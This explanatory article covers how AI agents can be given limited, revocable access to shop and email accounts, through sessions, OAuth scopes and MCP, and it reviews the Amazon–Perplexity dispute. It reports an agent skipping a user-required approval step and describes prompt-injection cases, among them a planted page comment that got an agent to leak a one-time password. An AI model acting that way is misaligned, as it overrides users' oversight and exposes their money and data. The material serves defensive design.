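# Giving AI agents limited, revocable access to personal accounts

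## What an agent can do with a logged-in account

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions in online services for a user, such as ordering groceries, booking trips or sorting mail. Many consumer agents are browser agents, which read web pages and click and type in a browser as a person would. An agent needs access to the user's accounts to be useful, and the easiest way to get it is to work in a browser where the user has already logged in. The agent can then do almost anything the user can. With limited, revocable access, the user instead gives the agent access to part of an account, up to a stated amount and for a stated time, and can take it back.

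Suppose a household buys much the same things every week. An agent reorders dish soap, coffee filters and cat food from one online shop, for at most $80 an order, and reads the shop's delivery messages in the user's email to find out what has arrived. To do this, the agent only needs to be able to fill a basket and pay for it in the shop account, and to read those messages in the mailbox.

### How a login session works

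HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, doesn't link a request to earlier ones, so sites have to do that themselves. MDN's *Session management*, a guide for web developers, describes the usual method. When a user logs in, the server records who they are, generates a long random string (the session ID) to identify that record, and sends the string to the browser, normally as a cookie. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to that site. The server uses the string to find the user's record and decide what the request may do.

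*Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current draft of the technical specification, gives an example in which the server sends a session ID, `SID=31d4d96e407aad42`, and the browser sends the same string back. According to OWASP's *Session Management Cheat Sheet*, a standard piece of web-security guidance, the session ID is temporarily equivalent to the strongest login method the site uses. If a user logs in with a password, a code from a phone and a fingerprint, anything that can send requests through that browser afterwards benefits from all three.

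When an agent clicks "Place order" in the user's browser, the shop receives the same request, with the same cookie, as when the user clicks it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) calls it "nearly impossible" to tell the two apart. The web's existing defences against forged requests do not help, because they check that a request came from the site's own form, and an agent opens and submits that form (Hossen, 2026, *The Agent Clicks Approve*).

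Sessions do expire, either after a period of inactivity or after a fixed time. Bingler and colleagues suggest two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session cookie. MDN also advises that a site may want to require a fresh login before a high-risk operation, such as changing the password. These measures guard against a thief who steals the session ID, but they do not distinguish an $80 order from an $800 one.

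*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) sorts browser agents by where they run, which affects whether they start with the user's logged-in sessions. An extension in the user's own browser inherits every active session there. An agent that opens a clean browser on the user's computer starts logged out, and so does one that runs in a remote browser, although some remote agents let the user log in and keep that state for later tasks. Starting logged out reduces the number of accounts an agent can reach, but it doesn't limit the agent's access within an account, because logging the agent in to a shop, for example, gives it a full session there.

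### Beyond the weekly order

With that session the shopping agent could typically:

- order anything the shop sells, in any quantity, on any card the user has saved;
- send the order to a new address, or buy gift cards;
- start a subscription, or cancel and return earlier orders;
- read the user's purchase history and edit their personal details.

The mailbox is the more dangerous of the two accounts. The job needs only one sender's messages, but a logged-in session gives the agent access to all of them, including bank notices and medical letters. The agent could also send mail in the user's name, delete messages, or set up a rule that forwards copies to someone else. Many services send password-reset links and login codes by email, so access to the mailbox could help the agent get into the user's other accounts. Hossen recounts one disclosed attack of this kind on a commercial browser agent.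 The user asked for a summary of a public page, and instructions in a comment on that page led the agent to fetch a one-time password from the signed-in mailbox and post it back.

### Error, overreach and prompt injection

An agent can cause harm without an attacker, for example by ordering twelve bottles instead of two or picking the wrong one of two saved addresses. Hossen tested this kind of error. The user's task allowed giving a piece of software access to an account named Billing Workspace Archive, but the approval page the agent reached was for Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. There were very few runs, all from June 2026, but they show that an agent can act on the wrong account even when the user has named the right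 one exactly.

Overreach is an action that the user's task did not call for. The shopping agent might join the shop's membership scheme because members get free delivery, or write to the courier to rearrange a delivery that the user was content with. The agent may carry out every step correctly, but the user never asked for the action. If the task is loosely worded, such as "keep the house stocked", it can be hard to decide whether the user asked for a particular action. In another of Hossen's scenarios, the user told the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the guide listed a web address that an attacker had planted to receive the account's billing events. The user had delegated work such as registering an address, but not the choice of that address.

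That planted address is also a case of prompt injection, where an agent wrongly treats text in a page, message or tool result as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how language models work. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates the user's instructions from material it was only supposed to read. So anyone whose text reaches the agent can try to direct it. For the shopping agent, that includes people who write product reviews, sellers who write descriptions, and anyone who can send an email that resembles a delivery notice ("Your parcel is on hold. Confirm the new address to release it"). The weakness is common in released products. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini,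 2026) reports that researchers tested seven AI browsers and could trick four into handing over personal data.

A filter that looks for hostile text addresses only prompt injection. An $80 cap limits the loss on an order whether the agent misread a quantity, decided to stock up for winter or followed instructions in a stranger's email.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

An agent in a full logged-in session has far more authority than its task needs. The general remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the authority its task requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, listed it as a design principle in 1975.

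Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but a program with the right authority can still use it on the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

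The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right when the user picked the file as a target. A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another, when nothing checks that the authority should apply to that target.

Narrower permissions would have solved only part of Hardy's problem. If the statistics file were the only file in the directory that the compiler could write to, the billing file would be safe, but a user could still name the statistics file and ruin it, and Hardy notes that it needs protection too. Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a ticket for the billing file can't make the compiler write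 to it.

Bingler and colleagues make a related criticism of cookies, which they describe as "ambient authority". A web address identifies the target of a request, and the browser adds the user's permission separately, even if someone else chose the address. A browser agent makes this worse because it chooses targets partly based on what it has just read. For example, it could use the user's session to order cat food and send it to an address from a stranger's email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will fully fix them. On that view, designers should focus more on limiting what a confused agent can do than on keeping hostile text away from it.

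### What a grant has to settle

An agent in the user's session is impersonating the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one access credential for another, gives the usual definitions of impersonation and delegation. If A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from B there. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and explicitly acts as B's representative.

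Impersonation and delegation differ in who appears to be acting, which doesn't determine how much the agent can do. Jones and colleagues point out that impersonation can also be limited in scope or time, or restricted to a single use. South still wants agents to use delegation instead, and the shopping case shows why. If each request carries both the user's identity and the agent's, the shop can apply a stricter rule to the agent, block it without logging the user out, and later establish which of them placed an order.

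South describes a proposal called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent cryptographically signs its web requests so that a site can verify which agent platform sent them. The signature doesn't show what the user has allowed the agent to do. South writes that the service has to know whether this agent may perform this action on behalf of this person at this time. For purchases, the permission also has to cover the goods and the money, and the user needs a way to back out if they change their mind.

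| What the grant must settle | In the shop account | In the email account |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent, acting for whom | The shopping agent, for the account holder | The same agent and user |
| Which actions | Fill a basket and place an order | Read messages |
| On which items | Listed household goods, sent to the home address | The shop's delivery messages |
| Up to what amount | $80 an order, one order a week | No spending |
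| Until when | A set date, such as three months ahead | The same date |
| How the user withdraws it | A control in the shop's settings | A control in the email provider's settings |

Leaving out one limit can make the others ineffective. An agent with a cap of $80 an order but no limit on the number of orders could spend $800 in an afternoon by placing ten orders.

### Where a limit can take effect

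The written terms protect people only if something refuses requests that break them, which can happen in five places. The model may have an instruction to spend no more than $80. The agent software can decline to carry out an action the model proposes, and the browser can block a site or a particular request. The account service, here the shop or the email provider, can reject the request. The payment network can decline the charge.

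The agent software has the user's original task, and the shop has the basket and the delivery address. A card network typically has the merchant and the total, which is enough to enforce an $80 limit but not to tell cat food from a gift card.

Limits on an agent differ in how an attacker can get round them, depending on where they are enforced. A limit given to the model is text, like the user's task and the contents of the page, and it holds only if the model keeps following it. A limit enforced outside the model can be a check in ordinary program code, such as whether a total is above 80. A persuasive email may change what the agent attempts, but it does not change the result of that check.

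Hossen tested whether a note planted on a page could get an agent to approve an outside program's access to the user's account. The agent's task was to read the page and summarise it. The two-sentence note claimed that an access review was holding up the work, and the agent followed a link and approved the access. With no defence, the attack succeeded every time. Hossen then instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task, not page text, could authorise an approval. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded, and one of ten approvals that the user had requested failed to go through.

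Next Hossen moved the rule into the service, which checked each request against a list of what the task allowed. The list was fixed before the agent started. No attack succeeded in 70 runs across two models and two kinds of attack, and all 73 legitimate requests went through. (For a direct comparison with the instruction, Haiku on the same pages had no successful attacks in ten runs.) The agent was just as misled as before. It sent the forbidden request in every run, 103 times in all, because it sometimes tried again after a refusal.

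Ten runs on one set of pages cannot establish a rate. The instruction worked much better on another version of the pages, which marked the planted note as untrusted and used standard permission wording. One attack in ten got through on that version. But users can't control how an attacker words a page, so protection that varies this much with the wording is hard to rely on. The instruction is still worth giving, and better models may follow such instructions more faithfully, but it should not be the only safeguard for the user's money.

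Hossen gave the service a correct list to check against, but a real shop would need to know that an agent was controlling the session and to receive the user's limits through a channel that web pages cannot write to. The service's check also covers only the requests that pass through it, so a cap on the ordinary order form does not limit gift card purchases made through a separate form without one. If the service offers no check, the browser, or a proxy that relays its traffic, can sometimes compare requests with the user's limits instead. Hossen notes that this works when the request contains all the relevant details but fails when only the service has them.

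An agent that is blocked from approving a request can still pass it on to the user. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the service blocked the planted approval, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step for the user, usually in the attacker's own words. Limits on the agent don't prevent a user who follows that advice from granting the access themselves.

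## Choosing how the agent gets into the account

A user can limit an agent before setting any permissions by choosing how it gets into the account. An agent that never logs in to a shop can't use the card saved there, even if a web page misleads it. The usual routes, from least to most exposed, are no login, a separate account, a connector, a separate browser profile, the user's everyday browser and a shared password. This order is approximate, because a connector with broad permissions can expose more than a browser profile that holds one unimportant login.

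### Keeping the agent out of the main account

A logged-out agent can search the shop, compare prices and draw up the list, and the user then logs in and places the order. The agent sees only public pages and what the user tells it, so it can't look up member prices, past orders or the saved address, and the user has to place the order every week. When a question about a delivery comes up, the user can paste the relevant message into the conversation. The agent never has access to the account, so the user has nothing to revoke afterwards, although the agent's provider may keep the pasted text.

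A separate account lets the agent finish the job without access to the user's main account. The user opens a second shop account with their home address and one low-limit card, then gives the agent the login. The agent can do anything in that account, but it can't see the main account's order history or use its other cards. To end access, the user removes the card and closes the account. A household sub-account, if the shop offers one, may work similarly, but the user should check what it shares with the main account. If it can charge the main account's cards, the agent can still spend the user's money even though the order history is separate.

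The user can limit access to a mailbox in the same way, by setting a rule that forwards the shop's delivery messages to a new address and letting the agent read only that address. Bank notices and password-reset links stay in the main mailbox, and deleting the rule stops the forwarding. A forged delivery notice could still reach the agent, but the agent would have much less private information to reveal.

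Separate accounts can complicate customer service. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser, at one time had its agents shop through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that customers could have trouble returning products bought that way. Users who open the second account themselves keep control of returns, but they can't use any paid membership attached to their first account on it, and the shop's terms may forbid a second account.

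### Connectors

A connector links an agent to an account service through an interface the service provides for other software. The user approves a set of permissions, and the agent receives a credential limited to those permissions instead of a password or a browser session (the next section explains how). An agent with permission only to read mail therefore cannot send it.

The agent can do only what the service has built into the interface. A shop might let connected software search its catalogue but not place an order, or it might have no connector at all. Permissions can also be broader than the task requires. For example, "read mail" can cover the whole mailbox when the agent needs only one sender's messages. Access is comparatively easy to end, because the user can disconnect the agent without changing a password or logging out anywhere.

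### Browser sessions and shared passwords

Most browsers let a user create several profiles, each with its own cookies and saved passwords. The user can log in to the shop in a new profile and run the agent only there. The agent then has full access to the shop account, including all the saved cards, but instructions planted in a product review can't send it to a logged-in email or bank session because the profile has none. The agent also can't complete steps that need another account, so the user has to fetch any login code the shop emails. To end the access, the user logs out of the shop in that profile and deletes the profile.

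A new browser profile separates websites from one another, but Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent running on the user's machine can still reach the files there. A remote browser avoids that problem and moves the logged-in session to the provider's computers. Some remote agents keep that session for later tasks, so the user has to log out inside the remote browser to end the agent's access.

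Letting the agent use the everyday browser is appealing largely because nothing stops working. The agent can reach every account with an active session and use permissions the user has given to websites. Shapira and colleagues describe an attack on agents that run as browser extensions, in which text on a page can make the agent join a video meeting. If the user has previously let the meeting site use the camera and microphone, the agent can turn them on without asking again. Disabling the extension stops the agent, but it doesn't undo a forwarding rule or subscription the agent has already set up.

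A shared password is worse because it still works after the session ends. Whoever has it can log in again from another computer, and on some sites can change the password and lock the user out. Any other accounts with the same password are exposed too. Login codes sent to the user's phone make it harder for the agent to log in unattended, which may tempt the user to turn the codes off. To end the access, the user has to change the password and log out all other devices, because on some sites a new password doesn't end existing sessions.

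### What a password manager protects

A password manager can fill in the shop's login form without showing the password to the language model. That way, a malicious page can't get the password out of the model, and the agent can't try it on other sites. The user gets much the same protection by taking over the browser at the login page, typing the password and handing control back.

After the login, however, the agent has the same session as before, so it can order anything on a saved card without learning the card number or the password.

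Keeping passwords from the agent or the company doesn't control what the agent does once it is inside the account. When Meta launched its assistant Muse in September 2026, it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Both statements could be accurate, since a company can store a password that its model can't read. Perplexity has described a different design for Comet, in which credentials stay on the user's device and never reach the company's servers (Insurance Journal, November 2025). That removes the need to trust the company's password storage.

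Other private details can leak too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a September 2026 Guardian report that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. An agent that orders groceries has to know the home address, so hiding the password wouldn't prevent that kind of disclosure.

### What users can set in current products

Most agent products have permission settings of some kind. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 products as of April 2026 for three controls: rules set in advance, approval while the agent works, and settings for how far its access extends. Each control was present in at least 14 products. Michael and Roesner checked by hand whether such features work as a user would expect, which the count does not measure.

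In late May and early June 2026, researchers tried five agents from two companies. They connected the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots to a Gmail account created for the experiment. They gave Claude Cowork and Codex, which run on the user's computer, access to a folder of files. The fifth agent was ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. The researchers gave each agent tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under every available setting, then withdrew access and tried again.

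In ChatGPT, the user's control over Gmail access depended on the route. In ordinary chat, with Gmail linked through a connector, ChatGPT required approval for every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, it accessed Gmail freely through a remote browser, and the researchers found no permissions to set for that browser and no opportunity to approve or deny what the agent did there.

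The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved actions itself. In the reported case, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They saw the same behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

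The harm in this case was slight, because asking for an email implies wanting a draft, and a draft reaches nobody until someone sends it. But the user had chosen to make this decision themselves, and the software went ahead without asking or telling them. They couldn't turn this behaviour off without cutting off the tool altogether. Codex also had an automatic reviewer, but it was off by default and had a visible switch, although the switch applied to every tool in the session at once. Claude Cowork let users grant access to a folder but not fully take it back.

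Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from outside, and they warn that the products change quickly. A user can repeat the essential test in a few minutes by connecting an account that doesn't matter, choosing the strictest setting short of a block, asking for a small action and seeing whether a prompt appears.

Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found similar problems in a wider sample of 18 commercial web agents. Their paper, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, appeared at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. As Michael and Roesner summarise the study, permissions were too coarse, options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive, and the authority that took effect in the system was broader than what users had approved in the interaction. For example, a user might think they were approving one look at a delivery notice while the agent gained standing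 access to the mailbox.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 designs from 2024 to 2026 for agent permissions that can differ from user to user. They compared how each design gets a rule from the user, translates it into something a computer can check, and enforces it. Six let people write rules in ordinary language. Five predict the rules from the user's request or the state of the task instead of asking for them. Others offer fixed choices, like the permission settings on a phone, or rules with a set structure, and one accepts program code. To enforce the rules, some designs use ordinary code, some use a second AI model as a judge, and three ask the user. Of those three, one asks every time, and the other two store the answer and apply it to later requests.

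Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Twelve designs had the first, eleven the second and twelve the third, but none fully achieved all three. In the shopping case, "Keep the house stocked, but nothing silly" takes no effort to write, but a program can't check it until something has turned "silly" into products and prices. If an AI model does that translation, it can get the rule wrong before any reliable enforcement begins.

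Most commercial products let users change permissions later. Only six of the 21 research designs clearly did, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Leaving out this option is a serious omission for a task like a weekly order that runs for months.

A user comparing browser agents can look for four controls. A logged-out mode keeps the agent out of existing sessions. Letting the user take over at login protects the password, but the user should check how long the resulting session lasts. A list of permitted sites keeps a shopping agent out of the user's email, and a built-in block on certain types of site, such as banks, protects people who never open the settings. All of these controls apply to whole sites, so once the user has allowed a shop, they don't stop the agent from buying a gift card there instead of cat food.

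### Whether the shop has to accept the agent

A service may not have to accept an agent just because the user has given it permission. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025, after the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser began shopping in customers' Amazon accounts.

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so software acting for an Amazon customer may shop there too, Search Engine Journal reported. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon objected that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and wanted agents to identify themselves. It also alleged that the assistant put customer data at risk and worsened the shopping experience. More broadly, Amazon argues that a business that makes purchases for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to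 take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal district court issued an injunction barring Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon customers' accounts. The court relied on an earlier case between Facebook and Power Ventures, in which users' consent no longer authorized Power Ventures' access once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission (PPC Land, *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*).

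The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on August 4, 2026. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions about where to go next, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity.

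The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left other kinds of claim open. The outcome might also differ for an agent in a remote browser, where the provider's own computers request the shop's pages. In a footnote, the court said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but thinks Perplexity might still face legal trouble.

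Users might also face legal claims. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against its customers, since the court identified them as the ones with access. One reason the judges gave for reading the statute narrowly was that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Goldman sees a conflict between the interests of users and site operators. People can't reasonably research whether they have legal permission to visit every site. Operators need to keep out hostile traffic, but they tend to claim more control than they need.

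The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reports that Amazon was now relying on contract law. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Muse's users saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

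For the household, that notice may matter more than who wins the hacking argument. A shop can refuse the agent's requests without going to court, even midway through a three-month arrangement. A connector is less likely to be blocked this way, because the service has chosen to offer it. Users who choose a browser route should read the shop's terms first and have another way to get the cat food.

### The argument for a right to delegate

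Some economists think shops should have less freedom to refuse AI agents. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a legal right for account holders to use an automated proxy for things they may already do by hand. The proxy would act openly as the user's representative and could do no more than the user's own account allows. The user could revoke its authority at any time. The right would not cover scraping, bypassing security checks or exceeding request limits.

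Their case rests on an economic model with a user, an agent provider and a platform such as the shop. Each first invests in something that is worth most if the three work together. The user sets up instructions and preferences, the provider adapts its agent to the shop's site, and the shop builds login and fraud systems. They bargain over the gains only after investing, and each one's share depends partly on what it could get without the others' agreement.

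If the shop controls access, then once the user and the provider have done their work, it can threaten to block the agent. Expecting this, both invest less, which economists call a hold-up problem. If the user controls access, the threat disappears, but the provider doesn't pay for all the harm its agent might do to the shop or to other customers, so it spends too little on safety. Zhang and Xu propose certification, under which the shop would have to admit any agent that met set standards for authorization, security, record-keeping and revocation, but could refuse any other.

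The model gives good reason to think that an unrestricted veto does harm, but it doesn't establish how much, because the simulations use illustrative values rather than estimates from a real dispute. Zhang and Xu accept that platform control can be better where the main concern is infrastructure or other people's privacy. Their argument is therefore stronger for a shop account than for a social network account, where an agent would see messages from people who never agreed to it. Much would also depend on who wrote the standards, since an expensive certificate could exclude small providers as effectively as a veto.

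### A route for the weekly order

The mailbox and the shop account can use different routes. The forwarding rule gives the agent nearly everything it needs from the mailbox at little risk, so choosing a route for the shop is usually harder.

| Situation | Route for the shop | Route for delivery messages |
|---|---|---|
| The user is happy to place the order each week | No login: the agent prepares the list | Paste in a message when needed |
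| The shop has a connector that can place orders | The connector, with the narrowest permissions that work | Forward them to a separate address |
| There is no connector, and the terms allow agents and second accounts | A separate account with one low-limit card | Forward them to a separate address |
| The order needs the main account's membership or history, and the terms allow agents | A separate browser profile, with a password manager or the user filling in the login | Forward them to a separate address |
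| The agent works only in the everyday browser | Choose another agent, or place the order by hand | Keep the agent out of the mailbox |
| The agent's provider asks for the password itself | Refuse, and use one of the routes above | Refuse, and forward the messages |
| The shop forbids or blocks agents | The user orders by hand from a list | Forwarding still works |

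## Granting part of an account with OAuth scopes

Most connectors get their permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to part of an account at another service without sharing a password. The application requests one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail or sending it, and the user approves or refuses. For example, the household could connect its shopping agent directly to Gmail instead of forwarding the shop's delivery messages to a separate address.

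### From the request to the mailbox

The user deals with the agent's software, Google's authorization server, and Gmail. The authorization server handles consent and issues credentials, and Gmail holds the messages. The steps below use Gmail as an example and follow *Authorization* (2026), the access rules of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other services.

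1. The agent's software opens the user's browser at Google's authorization server. The request names the application, the scopes it wants and the address for the reply. It also carries a hash, or one-way scramble, of a random secret that the software has just generated.
2. The user logs in on Google's own page, so the agent never handles the password. A consent screen then names the application and describes each scope in a line or so.
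3. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the agent's software with an authorization code. The code expires quickly and cannot open the mailbox.
4. The software sends the code to Google together with the original secret. Google hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from the first step, so a thief who intercepts the code alone can't use it.
5. Google returns an access token, the credential that the software attaches to its requests to Gmail. It may also return a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens later without asking the user.
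6. At each request, Gmail checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scope covers the operation. If not, Gmail refuses.

The last step, like the service-side check that Hossen tested, doesn't depend on the language model. Consent is easier to subvert because an agent working in the user's logged-in browser may be able to press "Allow" itself.

A Google access token normally lasts about an hour, but the grant lasts longer because the agent can use a refresh token to get new access tokens. The weekly job can therefore run for months, and it will keep running after the household has lost interest in the agent unless someone revokes the grant.

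### What "read mail" covers

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, counted ten scopes for Gmail, which between them control 79 methods (the separate operations that outside software can request). These six matter most to a mail-reading agent:

| Gmail scope | What the agent can do | Which messages |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Read headers, such as sender and subject, but not the text | All |
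| `gmail.readonly` | Read messages, attachments and settings | All |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail without reading any | New ones only |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail | Drafts and new ones |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, send, label and bin mail, but not delete it permanently | All |
| Full access | Everything above, plus permanent deletion | All |

These scopes limit what an agent can do in the mailbox, but they can't limit it to messages from one sender. To read one shop's delivery notices, the agent needs `gmail.readonly`, which also lets it read every other message. The metadata scope might be enough if the shop puts "delivered" in its subject lines, but it also exposes the subject line of every other message.

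A narrower grant would need a condition on the messages, such as "from this shop's domain, received since September 1". Google would have to apply it wherever Gmail returns mail, including searches, attachments and conversations that mix several senders. Google would also have to check the verified sending domain, since anyone can type the shop's name into the "From" line. Google already does something comparable for files with Google Drive's `drive.file` scope, which covers only files that the application created or that the user opened with it.

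If no such scope exists, another program can hold the broad token and pass only the shop's messages to the agent, but whoever runs that program has access to the whole mailbox. The forwarding rule also limits the agent to the shop's messages, without giving anyone a token.

### Asking for permissions only when needed

An application can start with few scopes and request more when a task needs them. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, a service that receives a request beyond the token's scope should refuse it and list the scopes the operation needs. The agent's software then sends the user back to a consent screen and retries the request. If the household later wants the agent to email the courier, the software requests `gmail.send` then, when the user can see why it is needed.

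This spares the user from approving permissions that the agent may never use, but it doesn't shrink the grant again afterwards. Under the rules, the software should request the new scopes together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions other tasks depend on. After sending one message to the courier, the agent can therefore still send mail every week. The first request can also be wider than necessary. If the service doesn't list the scopes an operation needs, the software should ask for all the scopes in the service's published list. That list is meant to be a minimal set, but each service writes its own.

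### Stating the item and the amount

A scope is a fixed label, so it has no room for an $80 limit or a list of groceries. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023 as RFC 9396, replaces or supplements the label with a structured description. A request to the shop could look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "household_order",
  "actions": ["place_order"],
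  "items": ["dish soap", "coffee filters", "cat food"],
  "max_total": {"amount": "80.00", "currency": "USD"},
  "deliver_to": "home_address"
}]
```

The extension requires the `type` field and defines a few common ones, including `actions`. The shop would have to define the rest, show them on its consent screen and check each order against them. An authorization server must reject a type it doesn't recognise, so an agent can only use types that the shop has adopted. An email provider could define a type with fields for the sender's domain and the earliest date, which would let the household limit access in ways that `gmail.readonly` doesn't allow.

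To enforce one order a week as well, the shop needs another field and a record of what the agent has already bought.

### Naming the agent and protecting the token

An ordinary token need not show whether the user or an agent is acting. Token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues also known as RFC 8693, can produce one that does. The software sends the authorization server a token representing the user and another representing the agent, and receives a new token in return. Its contents can include:

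```json
{
  "sub": "account_holder_4821",
  "act": {"sub": "shopping_agent"},
  "scope": "orders.create"
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the user whose authority the token carries, and `act` identifies the agent using it. If that agent passes work to a second agent, the server can nest one `act` entry inside another to keep a record of the earlier agent. The standard treats entries for earlier agents as information only, so the shop decides access from the user and the current agent.

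Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. A thief who copies the agent's Gmail token from a badly protected log can read the mailbox until the token expires. Binding the token to a cryptographic key prevents this. In one method, DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key to itself. It uses that key to sign a small proof for each request, stating the operation, the destination and the time. The service checks the signature against the public key tied to the token, so a copied token fails without the private key.

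Key binding protects against token theft but not against misuse by the agent that rightfully holds the token. If a forged delivery notice tricks the agent into opening a bank message, the agent's software will sign that request like any other.

### The Model Context Protocol's current rules

These refinements help only where agents and services support them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the usual way to connect the two, and the service's side of the connection is called an MCP server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the kits developers use to build with MCP.

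Authorization in MCP is optional, but servers that support it and are reached over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth rules, which include the secret in step 4 above. The agent's software must state which server a token is for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other server. This prevents one kind of confused deputy problem, in which a calendar server uses the token a user gave it to access the mail server.

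The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly tightened the checks on who the parties are. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the agent's software must now check the authorization server's name when a reply includes it, so that it doesn't send one server's code to another. The revision also discourages a registration method that let any program sign itself up. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation had criticised that method for filling services with applications that nobody could trace to a developer. The preferred replacement identifies an application by a web address where its developer publishes its details. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice, which seems right. They make it harder to connect to the wrong party but don't change how much access the agent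 is granted.

The core rules don't include Rich Authorization Requests or token exchange, so they provide no standard way to set an $80 cap or to name both the user and the agent in a token. In an August roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that the present design assumes "a person approving access in a browser" and lists key-bound tokens, agent identity and token exchange as unfinished work. The project has moved its next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027.

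MCP also governs only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. If a separate company runs the MCP server for mail, that server needs its own grant from Gmail, and South notes that the protocol treats this second authorization separately. The agent might have permission to call a single "check deliveries" tool while the company running the tool holds `gmail.modify`.

### Authenticated delegation

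South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller record of who has authorised what. It extends OpenID Connect, the layer on top of OAuth that many sites use for "Sign in with Google" buttons. The user logs in to an identity provider such as Google and registers the agent there. The agent then carries three tokens:

- an ID token for the user, the same kind that existing logins use;
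- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations;
- a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two. It states the agent's permissions and when they expire, and it can include an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn them.

A shop receiving all three could confirm that this agent represents this customer and may place household orders until March. Because the delegation token refers to both the customer and the agent, another agent can't present it as its own.

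South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") from limits on resources, such as files, accounts and tools. They recommend enforcing resource limits with rules in a fixed format, because ordinary software can check them reliably. Users could still state these limits in plain language. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to use the folders for one project but not the financial ones, a language model turns that into a list of folders, and the user corrects and approves the list. South and colleagues leave testing how reliably models do this translation to future work.

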